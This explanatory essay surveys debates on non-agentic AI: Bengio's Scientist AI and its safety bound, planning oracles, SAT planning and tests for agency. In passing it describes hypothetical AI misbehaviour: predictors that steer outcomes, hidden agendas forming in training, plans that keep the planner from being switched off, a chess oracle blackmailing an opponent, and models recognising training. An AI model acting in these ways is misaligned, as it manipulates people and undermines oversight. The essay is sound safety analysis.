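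The authors also hold that a goal requires a persistent state to track it, which is one reason they want Scientist AI to start afresh with each query. This argument is less convincing, because the self-driving taxi that wipes its memory after every decision still has a destination, supplied by its program or input. Starting afresh makes it harder for a system to develop a plan over many queries, but a network's fixed weights could still encode a goal.

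### The world model and the inference machine

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories about what causes what, written as logical statements, and weighs them against the data. The inference machine uses the weighted theories to answer questions. If *D* is the data, *T* a theory of length ℓ(*T*) bits, *X* a question and *Y* a possible answer, the ideal calculation is roughly

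$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T), \qquad P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

The first formula gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. The second averages their predictions, on the assumption that the question gives no evidence about which theory is right. Suppose two theories explain a drug trial equally well, but one implies that a higher dose will certainly cause liver damage and the other implies that it won't. The system should report a 50% chance of damage. A network trained in the usual way might learn only one of the theories and make a confident prediction without good reason.

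The authors separate the parts because describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody can compute perfect play. Once the world model has the rules of a domain, it can generate as many practice questions as the developers' computing power allows, and a neural network can learn to answer them. More computing power should then bring the network's answers closer to the ideal. In 2025, however, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories within single domains, and the authors acknowledged that nobody had yet shown how to scale them up.

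Training would use a fixed body of data and adjust only the network's parameters. Each well-posed question has one correct probability given the data and the prior, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer based on the effects of giving it. A real network will only approximate that probability, and its errors leave some room for such a choice.

Scientist AI has three of the six properties in the original claim. It maps a query to a probability, it stores nothing between queries, and its designers intend that nothing selects its outputs for their consequences. It lacks the other three because it represents time, causes and a world far beyond any single task. The 2025 proposal suggested leaving the AI out of queries, or stipulating that its answer had no effect on anything. By 2026, it was also supposed to represent its own influence. Like the traffic office's program, the version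 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* must be able to answer questions of the form "what would happen if the system released this prediction?"

The predictor is non-agentic, but systems that people build with it may not be. The 2025 proposal includes a second network that suggests experiments according to how much they would reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. By the commenter's test, this network looks like a planner, because the experiment is its free parameter and expected information is its criterion. It would serve as a planning oracle for laboratories, with people running the experiments and Scientist AI screening out harmful ones. Its options would exclude tampering with the source of the information.

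### Training that ignores consequences

The 2026 design begins by changing what the system learns from. If a flat-earth website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the training data record only that the website made the claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate variable, which the system must consider as one possible explanation of why someone wrote it. A single fact can explain what thousands of people have written in many languages, so the designers expect the system to do better by working out the facts than by imitating the writers. This directly answers Yudkowsky's worry about imitation. But the design specifies only what the conversion of raw text must achieve and doesn't include a finished algorithm for it.

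Their second requirement, "consequence-invariance", is that no part of the training process may reward or select a predictor because of what would follow from using its answers. For example, training can penalize the system for misjudging the probability of a war but can't reward it for preventing one.

The formal definition uses relabellings of the future, which swap possible futures but leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if applying any such relabelling to the predictors makes no difference to how likely each training step is. If training favoured a predictor because it made one of two equally probable futures happen, swapping those futures would change which predictor training favoured, so the training would not meet the definition.

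The authors illustrate this with a number *z* that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast influences the direction. Let *b*(*z*) be the amount by which the forecast probability of an upward move exceeds one half. When the prior treats up and down alike, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

This rule excludes only some kinds of steering. A predictor that steered *z* towards +5 from every starting point would break it, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. A predictor that steered *z* towards 0 would satisfy it, since 0 is its own mirror image. The authors say that more such symmetries give more protection, but they do not analyse how many a realistic system would have.

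They also do not expect a half-trained network to be invariant, because its errors will be lopsided. They need a further argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network by accident.

### The safety bound

Before releasing an answer, the 2026 design would use the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm. If the estimated increase is too large, a separate program would withhold the answer. This guardrail openly takes consequences into account, and its rules are meant to be explicit so that people can audit them. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would raise the risk of the harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place.

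The authors group predictors into bands according to their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They then prove that at any point in training

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. If one random predictor in a billion is dangerous at every level of loss, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, then the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

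The proof takes a few lines, but the hard part is showing that both quantities are small. For *C*_bad, the paper argues that consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, and for *R*_shell, that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Its example is a mental-health chatbot monitored by the predictor. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

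The authors say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because a network's errors often share a cause. A predictor that treated a gentle tone as a sign of safety might misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If one predictor in 10,000 had that flaw, *R*_shell would be at least 10^−4.

Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The paper suggests training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The theorem also measures danger by the ideal answers given the available data, so it may not count a hazard that the data don't reveal.

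LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for this work, describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. This fairly summarizes what the researchers hope to show, but they have not measured either of the numbers it depends on. The release also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the ideal predictor, but a cautious guardrail would still withhold some accurate and useful answers.

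The press release describes proposed experiments, not results. LawZero has published an experiment on existing language models, but not on Scientist AI itself. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, by masking some of it or adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often answered perfectly. Developers have used this kind of masking in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to recognise when it is in training. If it could, good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of good behaviour later, which is a reason to want safety arguments that don't rely on behaviour alone.

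### Objections and the authors' replies

The worry that an oracle judged on accuracy would make the world more predictable applies to Scientist AI too. Bengio and his co-authors reply in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this could pay off only if results from the deployed system fed back into its training. They forbid that within a training run, and they also forbid developers to choose between saved versions of a network by how well each performed after release. Later events may enter the data for a new system, but only as ordinary observations. This answers the objection for a single run. It's less clear what happens over several generations, if developers keep the designs whose earlier versions turned out well. (Predictions that make themselves true are a separate problem, which can arise without any feedback to training.)

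Others worry that a planner with its own goals could form inside the network even though nobody rewarded it. The 2025 proposal gives two reasons to think this unlikely. A theory that contains a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe, and ten extra bits cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Planning would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate answers. Both reasons assume that the agenda does not make predictions more accurate, and the proposal calls for more research on this threat. In 2026 its authors relied mainly on the safety bound, which is meant to apply whatever causes the errors.

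A related problem is that a network's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally. Researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge. The 2026 design addresses it with an "Explainer", which proposes statements that might be relevant to a question. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and uses them to reach its answer, so a plausible explanation that did not support the answer should lower the training score. The authors concede this is only a partial solution, because a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words.

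The Explainer is also relevant to Yudkowsky's worry that a system which only estimates probabilities could not decide what to think about next. It learns which statements help to answer a question, so it does select the system's thoughts for their usefulness. But it selects them for what they contribute to a prediction, as a chess program selects positions to examine, and not for their effects on people. If a task needs more initiative than that, the plan is to put the extra agency in separate code and have the predictor check what that code proposes.

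Critics can also ask whether the system will understand questions about plain facts, since nearly all of its data outside mathematics and science consists of people's claims. The authors reply that the system practises on such questions whenever it considers whether a claim is true. They expect what it learns to carry over to new subjects because language is built from reusable parts, and they suggest testing this by asking the same question in different wordings and languages. That it will carry over is still an assumption, and the guardrail depends on it too. "Will this answer cause harm?" is a question about facts, and a system that had learned only what people tend to say about harm could get it wrong.

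## The case that finding good plans is enough, whatever the design

Some people think a system that finds good plans can be dangerous even if it lacks the power to act, like Karnofsky's tool, knowledge of itself, like Byrnes's oracle, or a preference among outcomes, like Bengio's predictor. Suppose a system returns plans that work in a difficult domain such as medicine. Nearly all possible sequences of steps would achieve nothing there, so some process has selected steps by where they lead. A powerful process of this kind can also find plans that reach their target by harming people. On this view, the risk comes from the search and the plan it finds, and it makes little difference whether the system or a person carries out the plan.

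### The planning oracle

Karnofsky sketched his tool as a short program that scores every possible action and reports the best one. In a 2012 reply, Yudkowsky called the tool a planning oracle and objected that the sketch leaves out how the program would work out what the user wants, predict the consequences, search a range of actions too large to check one by one, and explain its choice.

Even a real route planner doesn't check every route. A common method called A* always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

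$$f(n) = g(n) + w\,h(n)$$

Here *g*(*n*) is the travel time to point *n*, *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the time remaining, and *w* is 1. If the estimate never exceeds the true time remaining, A* finds the fastest route. Raising *w* above 1 usually speeds up the search, but the route it returns may take up to *w* times as long as the fastest one. If *w* is 1.5 and the fastest route takes 20 minutes, the program could return one that takes 30. The route therefore depends on the search method as well as the goal. Yudkowsky expected the same of any planner whose problems are too large to search completely, so we could not predict its plan from its goal alone.

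Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. Short solutions are hard to find, even though a program can calculate exactly where any sequence of turns will leave the cube. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing software to exploit it. He concluded that to improve on humanity's solutions, a planning oracle would have to be able to do original computer science and write its own code.

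Commenters doubted this. One pointed out that automated theorem provers had produced results that people hadn't, without doing humanlike research or rewriting themselves. The finished cube solver supports the commenters, because it searches very well and has no options outside the puzzle. But the people who invented it had general abilities, which supports Yudkowsky. His conclusion holds for an oracle that must invent such methods itself, which is only one kind of tool.

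He also thought explaining a plan was harder than it looks. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to check that the protein will fold as promised. Developers could reward the oracle for plans that people understand, but then it would be optimising partly for the reader's state of mind. The scoring rule described earlier evaluates a plan as if people will carry it out, which removes the incentive to persuade when the oracle picks a plan but doesn't settle how it should pick an explanation.

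Karnofsky answered with a version of AIXI that would calculate the best action and display it. Yudkowsky replied that the programs AIXI uses for prediction have nothing in common except that they output the next bits of sensory data. One program might model atoms and another something no human would recognise, so the display would have no fixed representation to translate. Karnofsky thought that normal software had repeatedly overcome such problems, and again cited Google Maps. But programmers choose to have a map service represent roads and travel times, while nobody chooses what a machine's learned model represents.

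### One plan for real and imaginary worlds

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2021, in a long written conversation with Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo imagined a planner that takes any situation *s* and any goal *g* and returns a plan that would lead from one to the other:

$$\pi^*(s, g) = \arg\max_{\pi}\ P(g \mid s, \mathrm{do}(\pi))$$

The planner would work just as well for imaginary situations, such as a siege in a novel. Ngo thought this set it apart from an agent trying to achieve something in its actual situation.

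Yudkowsky granted that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be somewhat safer. But the right-hand side of the formula is the same whether or not *s* is real. If someone enters a description of our world, the planner returns the same plan that an agent with goal *g* would choose. A plan that would kill the operators in the hypothetical situation might kill the real ones too.

Some difference remains, and Yudkowsky agreed when Nate Soares, the moderator, pointed it out. A planner that halts after returning its plan does nothing further to protect that plan, but the plan itself may include protective steps. For example, if people have to consult the planner at every stage, a plan that keeps the planner running is more likely to succeed than one that lets someone switch it off.

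To separate the danger from the idea of a scheming mind, Yudkowsky suggested picturing a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The time machine has no beliefs or wishes, but if some output would lead to machines that kill the programmers and make more paperclips, it may emit that output. The thought experiment shows that a process can select harmful outputs without any psychology, but it can't show how likely a limited search is to find them, because the time machine is assumed to have unlimited reach.

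The search also need not happen while the system is running. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, its brain adjusts slightly, and next time the cat may simply respond to a pattern. It might not be searching at that moment, even though its responses work because of past successes and failures. This makes the claim that "something has searched over consequences" easier to defend but less informative. If that search can be done by training or evolution, then a working plan is weak evidence that the system which produced it can search for other plans.

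Ngo thought people seek power largely because doing so benefited their ancestors, whereas a network trained on mathematics or science would have no such history. He took GPT-3's ability to do some reasoning without being very agentic as partial evidence that reasoning and agency are separable. Yudkowsky replied that training a system to drive red cars will give it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wants that, and he expected skill at hard science to overlap with skill at gaining power in the same way. When Ngo asked whether training could make a planner spend 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating people, Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system that designs nanomachines.

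Yudkowsky conceded more about mathematics. He said a program that only outputs proofs for a computer to check, with an outer program directing its search, might be far better than people at mathematics and not very agentic. Science seemed less promising to him because it requires hypotheses about the real world and, usually, experiments chosen for what they will reveal. He said his model of intelligence ruled out very little in principle. His disagreement with Ngo was about what current training methods would find first, and neither offered an experiment that could settle it.

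### How rare good plans are

The LessWrong user Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, restated Yudkowsky's argument through a partly fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, since resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, because those values are complex and a plan must meet many extra conditions to respect them. There is no agent in this example, and Wentworth says the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search" rather than in the AI that decides and acts, where people locate it.

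An optimist could read the plans and throw out the bad ones. Commenters disagreed about how hard that would be. If one plan in 100 is good, finding it takes about 7 bits of selection (log₂ 100), and if one in 10 billion is good, it takes about 33. One commenter saw no difference in kind between these numbers. Another replied that if only one plan in 100 million is good and each takes ten hours to judge, finding one by sampling would take a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. The first commenter answered that judges can compare plans and move towards the better ones, as researchers did when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. That works if nearly good plans look better than bad ones, but a plan that misleads its judges would also win comparisons.

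The meaning of "most plans" also depends on how plans are counted. One commenter proposed "most *simple* plans that are likely to work". "Build a powerful agent and give it the problem" takes one line, whereas a list of everything the agent would then do might fill a library. Another commenter explained why shortening a long plan tends to produce a plan like this. A research plan written in advance must provide for every result, and 30 experiments in sequence, each with two possible results, produce more than a billion branches. A shorter plan replaces the branches with a reasoner that decides what to do as results come in.

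A plan may create or empower an agent, which weakens the case for relying on a system because it "only writes plans". But people could also do the reasoning themselves. They could run one experiment, return to the planner with the result and ask for the next step, though this would be slower.

### Chess, a poem and a company

Ngo responded to Raemon by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, because chess engines beat grandmasters without seeking power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem too, and probably for the Riemann hypothesis. Even if the argument holds for taking over the galaxy, a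 defender still has to explain why curing cancer is more like that than like playing chess.

The history of computer chess supported his view. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program good enough to beat the best chess players would also be intelligent enough to give up chess for philosophy. Programs later beat the best players without that kind of intelligence.

Several people answered that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be unsafe even at chess, because it might seize extra computers or drug the grandmaster. Ngo replied that he was asking about the *first* AI able to do each task. A highly intelligent and highly agentic AI would probably misbehave on almost any task, so its behaviour is little evidence of what the task requires. Another commenter suggested that danger depends on how tricky a task is and how closely it is tied to the real world. Ngo asked why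 danger should begin at that level of trickiness rather than at half or ten times that level.

The most useful answers concerned which options the search covers. A chess engine is safe because its programmers can describe every option it has, and all of them are legal moves. More computing power will make it play better but will never lead it to blackmail. An oracle that models the players as well as the board could find that strategy. One commenter imagined it advising a player to ask his grandmaster opponent about a trip to Madrid, which would hint that the player knows about an affair and frighten the grandmaster into losing.

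Whether a company succeeds depends on what its customers and rivals do. A commenter accepted that a narrow trading algorithm might make a billion dollars on the stock market, but thought that selling a real product against strong competition would require outwitting people, which is close to the ability everyone is worried about. The poem falls in between, because its quality depends on readers, and a broad enough search might find ways to influence them besides writing a good poem.

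A search for a cancer cure may or may not include options involving people. The optimiser described earlier, which looked for chemicals in a model of cells, had no such options, but a search for a complete plan, including money, trials and official approval, would have a great many. Ngo's list therefore shows that a task's difficulty alone isn't enough to make the argument apply. The argument begins to apply when a search covers the ways people will respond, and it gets stronger as the search covers more of them. There is still no exact threshold, and somebody may yet find a narrow method for a task that everyone expected to need a broad one.

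### A key, a door and two steps

A program can be broad enough to plan without any concept of time or causation, as a method from 1992 shows. A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. In *Planning as satisfiability*, Kautz and Selman proposed using such solvers to find plans.

Suppose a robot stands at a locked door with a key on the floor beside it, and has two steps to open the door. *K*ₜ means the robot has the key at moment *t*, and *O*ₜ means the door is open at that moment. *G*ₜ means the robot grabs the key in the step that starts at *t*, and *U*ₜ means it unlocks and opens the door in that step. There are ten variables, since *K* and *O* are defined at moments 0, 1 and 2, and *G* and *U* for the steps starting at 0 and 1.

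| What the rule means to us | Formula, for *t* = 0 and 1 where *t* appears |
|---|---|
| At first the robot has no key and the door is shut | ¬K₀, ¬O₀ |
| At the end the door is open | O₂ |
| Opening the door requires the key | Uₜ → Kₜ |
| Actions have their effects | Gₜ → Kₜ₊₁, Uₜ → Oₜ₊₁ |
| Nothing changes without an action | (¬Kₜ ∧ Kₜ₊₁) → Gₜ, (¬Oₜ ∧ Oₜ₊₁) → Uₜ |
| The key stays in hand and the door stays open | Kₜ → Kₜ₊₁, Oₜ → Oₜ₊₁ |
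| The robot does one thing at a time | ¬(Gₜ ∧ Uₜ) |

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and an arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". *A Good Snowman is Hard to Plan* (2023) gives the same general recipe: actions imply their preconditions and effects, and "frame axioms" rule out changes that no action explains.

A solver can work out every value by elimination. *K*₀ is false, so *U*₀ must be false, because opening the door requires the key. *O*₀ and *U*₀ are both false, so *O*₁ is false too. *O*₂ must be true, and because *O*₁ is false, this requires *U*₁. *U*₁ requires *K*₁, and *K*₁ requires *G*₀. It follows that *G*₁ is false and *K*₂ is true. Of the 1,024 ways to assign true and false to ten variables, this is the only one that satisfies the formula, and it contains the plan, in which the robot grabs the key and then opens the door. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*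 (2025) describes encodings in which satisfying assignments correspond one-to-one with plans within the length limit.

With only one step allowed, the formula has no solution, because *O*₁ requires *U*₀ and *U*₀ requires the missing key. Planners of this type usually try zero steps, then one, then two, until a formula has a solution.

#### Where the time is

The solver receives rules about numbered variables, without the words "key", "door" or "before". If we number *K*₁ as 2 and *U*₁ as 10, one of the rules is "not 10, or 2". The same rule could describe a dinner party at which guest 10 will attend only if guest 2 does. If a guest list produced the same set of rules, the solver would do the same work and return the same answer. The solver also doesn't make its deductions in the order of events. In the example, it jumps from the start to the end and then works backwards.

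The formula contains the model of time and causes. Kautz and Selman discuss "anomalous models", in which the world changes although no action occurs, or an action occurs although its preconditions are false. If we delete the rule that nothing changes without an action from our example, a solver may return a "plan" in which the robot does nothing and the door is open at the end. If we delete the rule about needing the key, it may have the robot open the door without the key.

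Something has to write those rules. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) uses a separate encoder, which takes a planning task and a number of steps and returns a formula. *Automatic SAT-compilation of planning problems* (1997) describes a compiler that can generate eight major encodings of a planning problem by combining four ways of representing actions with two kinds of frame axiom. The solver can be a general-purpose program. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) used an off-the-shelf solver to look for planning problems that force long solutions, and found one with six true-or-false state variables whose shortest plan has 39 actions.

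Defenders of non-agentic AI can fairly say that the solver is harmless on its own. It has all six properties listed at the start, and it can't plan actions in the world without a formula that describes the world. Someone who wants to know what the solver could do should inspect the formula it is given.

Their opponents can fairly say that the search for a plan took place inside a component that represents neither time nor causes. But examining that component alone would not show whether the complete system plans. The solver also doesn't need bad intentions to return a bad plan. Suppose we add an action, "smash the door", which requires no key. A one-step plan now exists, and the planner will return it because it tries short plans first. Nothing in the formula represents the value of an undamaged door. This is a small example of Wentworth's point that the trouble comes from what satisfies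 the request, not from the solver's character.

The formula and the solver are easy to tell apart here because people wrote the encoder. If a single neural network learned both to represent a problem and to search for a solution, the two parts might be hard to tell apart or might not be separate at all.

### Agents without a shared clock

The variables for the door are still numbered by moment, as if everything shared a single timeline. Planners can loosen this assumption. The encoding in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) lets several actions share a step, with extra constraints to ensure that they would also work one after another. Wentworth went further in *Against Time in Agent Models* (2022), arguing that models of agents should not assume a single timeline.

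His argument comes from programming. Suppose a database field contains "foo", and a second store, called a cache, is meant to hold a copy of it. Process 1 changes the field to "bar" and then writes "bar" to the cache. Process 2 reads the field and then writes what it read to the cache. Each process takes its two steps in order, but one process can act between the other's steps, so the four steps can occur in six orders. Five of them leave the cache correct. In the sixth, process 2 reads "foo", process 1 takes both its steps, and process 2 then writes the outdated "foo" to the cache.

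No single timeline can show which orderings the programmer can rely on. Process 2's first step is not definitely before or after either of process 1's two steps, so a timeline would have to place it at the same moment as both. But process 1's two steps can't be at the same moment, because the first definitely precedes the second.

Wentworth's solution is a graph of computations connected by arrows, with no loops. One computation comes before another only if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. An agent is a chunk of the graph, and its boundary is a cut that separates the chunk from everything else. He called this boundary "not-quite-right" but a good place to start. AIXI, by contrast, alternates between action and perception in numbered cycles.

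One commenter, Ramana Kumar, warned that real hardware can be worse than this. Suppose *X* and *Y* both start at 0. One program writes 1 to *X* and then reads *Y*, while another writes 1 to *Y* and then reads *X*. Whatever order the four steps happen in, the last read comes after both writes, so it should return 1. But on some machines both reads can return 0, because reads and writes are not indivisible. The graph can still work, but only if its points represent small enough events.

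This construction removes the shared clock but keeps causation. Wentworth notes that "causal model" is another name for the same graph. So a system could be an agent without a global notion of time, but his argument gives no reason to think it could be one without causation.

### A mind without cause and effect

Donald Hobson replied to Wentworth that the graph fails in a universe where time can loop back on itself, and pointed to a more general scheme that merges inputs and outputs into "aputs". A computer could, for example, produce a universe by listing every conceivable history and deleting those that break the universe's laws. Nothing in that universe would happen because of something earlier.

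An aput is a link between a mind and the rest of such a universe, with a value of 0 or 1. A mind with *n* aputs is a set *S* of strings of *n* bits, and the computer deletes every history in which the aputs form a string outside *S*. Choosing what to do means choosing *S*:

$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \in C}\ \sum_{h \in H} w(h)\,U(h \cap S)$$

Each *h* is a possible universe, represented by the strings that its laws allow, and *w*(*h*) is its weight, which can be larger for simpler universes. *U* scores the strings that both the universe and the mind allow. *C* contains the sets that the mind can physically adopt.

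Suppose a mind has two aputs. The first records whether a fire breaks out and the second whether the sprinklers run. There are 16 possible sets of two-bit strings. An ordinary machine must accept either value of the first bit and give exactly one response to each, which leaves four sets. One of them is {00, 11}, which means running the sprinklers exactly when there is a fire. If physics allowed the other sets, the mind could adopt {00} instead. Every history with a fire would then be inconsistent, so there would be no fire, although the mind had done nothing beforehand to prevent one. But the mind can't rule out a history in which nobody ever switches it on, if that history is also consistent.

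No one could build this, and it would have to search a space exponentially larger than AIXI's. But it defines goal-directed choice without using time or causation. It still has a set of options, a criterion and a model of which things go together, which is close to the test for agency that a commenter proposed under Byrnes's post.

In our universe, *C* and *H* would reintroduce the facts about what comes first and what depends on what, just as the clauses reintroduced the order of key and door. A planner's search procedure can therefore work without a model of time or causation, but its plans will work here only if it receives those facts in some form.

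## Tests for whether a system is an agent

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed defining an agent by its parts: a free parameter for its actions, a world model and a criterion. To apply this definition, someone has to look inside the system and recognise those parts, which is easy with a short route-finding program and hard with a large neural network. Researchers have therefore also proposed tests based on what a system does, or on what it would do if circumstances changed.

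People have disagreed about the word "agent" for decades. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that the term had defied attempts at a single accepted definition. They described a weak notion of agency, in which an agent works autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to its surroundings and takes the initiative. Their stronger notion adds humanlike properties such as belief, intention and obligation. None of the three route finders meets even the weak notion, because none does anything until a driver asks. But the steering version shows a false travel time because of how drivers will react to it, so a useful test should at least separate it from the other two.

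### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The design stance uses how its makers designed it. The intentional stance treats the system "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, we are justified in calling something an agent when the intentional stance is useful for predicting it.

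*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics does better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, the paper uses the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is short. The network only maps a board position to a move, so the intentional stance, which describes a system by what it wants, can suit a system that is just a function.

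If we assume that the steering version of the route finder wants short trips, we can predict that it will show 25 minutes for both roads on a crowded evening. The same assumption gives the wrong answer for the forecasting version, which we can predict from its design, since it shows the times it forecasts. The graph version resembles the thermostat while the roads are quiet, because "it returns the smallest total" and "it wants the driver to arrive soon" predict the same answer. On a crowded evening it still returns Road A, which only the description of its design predicts.

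The result of this test depends on who is predicting. An engineer with the steering version's code could predict its behavior by running a copy, without referring to any goals.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and his co-authors turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal and work out its outputs from that. Given a record of inputs *x* and outputs *y*, and starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

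$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

Here *M*_d is the probability of the outputs averaged over a list of possible devices, and *M*_g is the same average over a list of possible agents. Each agent has a goal and an error rate, so the agents don't have to be perfect.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in the cell ahead. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations and 4^24 possible rules. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons.

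When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the list of agents as under the list of devices, which gave a 99.9% probability that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. The test still classified it as an agent when it took a clumsy route to the blue balloon, in 66 steps instead of 36. When it moved at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was a device was 92%, although neither list predicted its moves well.

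The results depend on which agents and devices are on the lists. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. It counted as an agent only when the researchers let the agents on their list switch goals. Without that option, the devices predicted its moves far better. The comparison also somewhat favored the agents, which could plan with the whole map while the devices reacted to one cell. A device that could read its own position would have needed only a short table of moves to copy the straight run. If the list contains every computable device, some of those devices are interpreters that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and his co-authors accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

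To apply the formula to the route finders, suppose we watch each program on ten crowded evenings. The device description predicts an accurate forecast each time, and the agent description predicts whichever display gives the shortest trips. Let each description assign 90% probability to the display it predicts and 10% to the other. The steering version matches the agent description every time, so the odds favour that description by 9^10 to one, or about 3.5 billion to one. The forecasting version gives the same odds in favour of the device description. On ten quiet evenings, the accurate display also gives the shortest trips, so the probability stays at 50% for both programs.

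### Changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

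Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Suppose we put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

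In an ordinary causal graph of this example, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. A *mechanised* causal graph adds a point for the rule behind each of these three: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placing of the cheese. Experimenters change one rule at a time while holding the others fixed. If moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, they draw an arrow from the placing of the cheese to the decision rule.

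Two further experiments show why the mouse adapts. In the first, its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In the second, the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, and it stops adapting to anything, so it had been adapting because of the effects its choices would have.

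Cutting off a system's effects in this way distinguishes the forecasting version from the steering version. Suppose roadworks slow Road B. The longer trips enter the log, and the forecasting version raises its figure for B. If the traffic office then disconnects the screens so that no driver sees the figures, the forecasts will still change with the roadworks. The forecasting version's adaptation doesn't depend on its effect on drivers, so it isn't an agent on this test. With the screens disconnected, every display by the steering version would lead to the same average trip, so roadworks would not lead it to change the display. The graph version doesn't adapt to the roadworks or the disconnection unless someone edits its numbers.

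With the screens on, whether the steering version passes depends on how its engineers wrote it. Suppose drivers grow suspicious and start doing the opposite of what the display suggests. If the log records how drivers reacted to earlier displays, the program will pick a new display and pass. If the engineers wrote the drivers' reactions into the code as fixed numbers, it will keep showing 25 for both roads and fail, even though it still chooses its display by comparing predicted results.

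#### Whether the training process counts

By Kenton and his colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone would not be an agent, because it doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a system trained by trial and error usually stops learning when training ends, so the frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They think it is often right to include the creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

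The test tells us little about a hand-written program if we include the people who wrote it. The town would have written all three route finders differently if drivers always did the opposite of what they were told, so all three pass on this version. Including the training process tells us more about a trained network, because training can adapt a system to its effects on people without anyone intending this. Bengio's consequence-invariance in effect requires the training process to fail this test.

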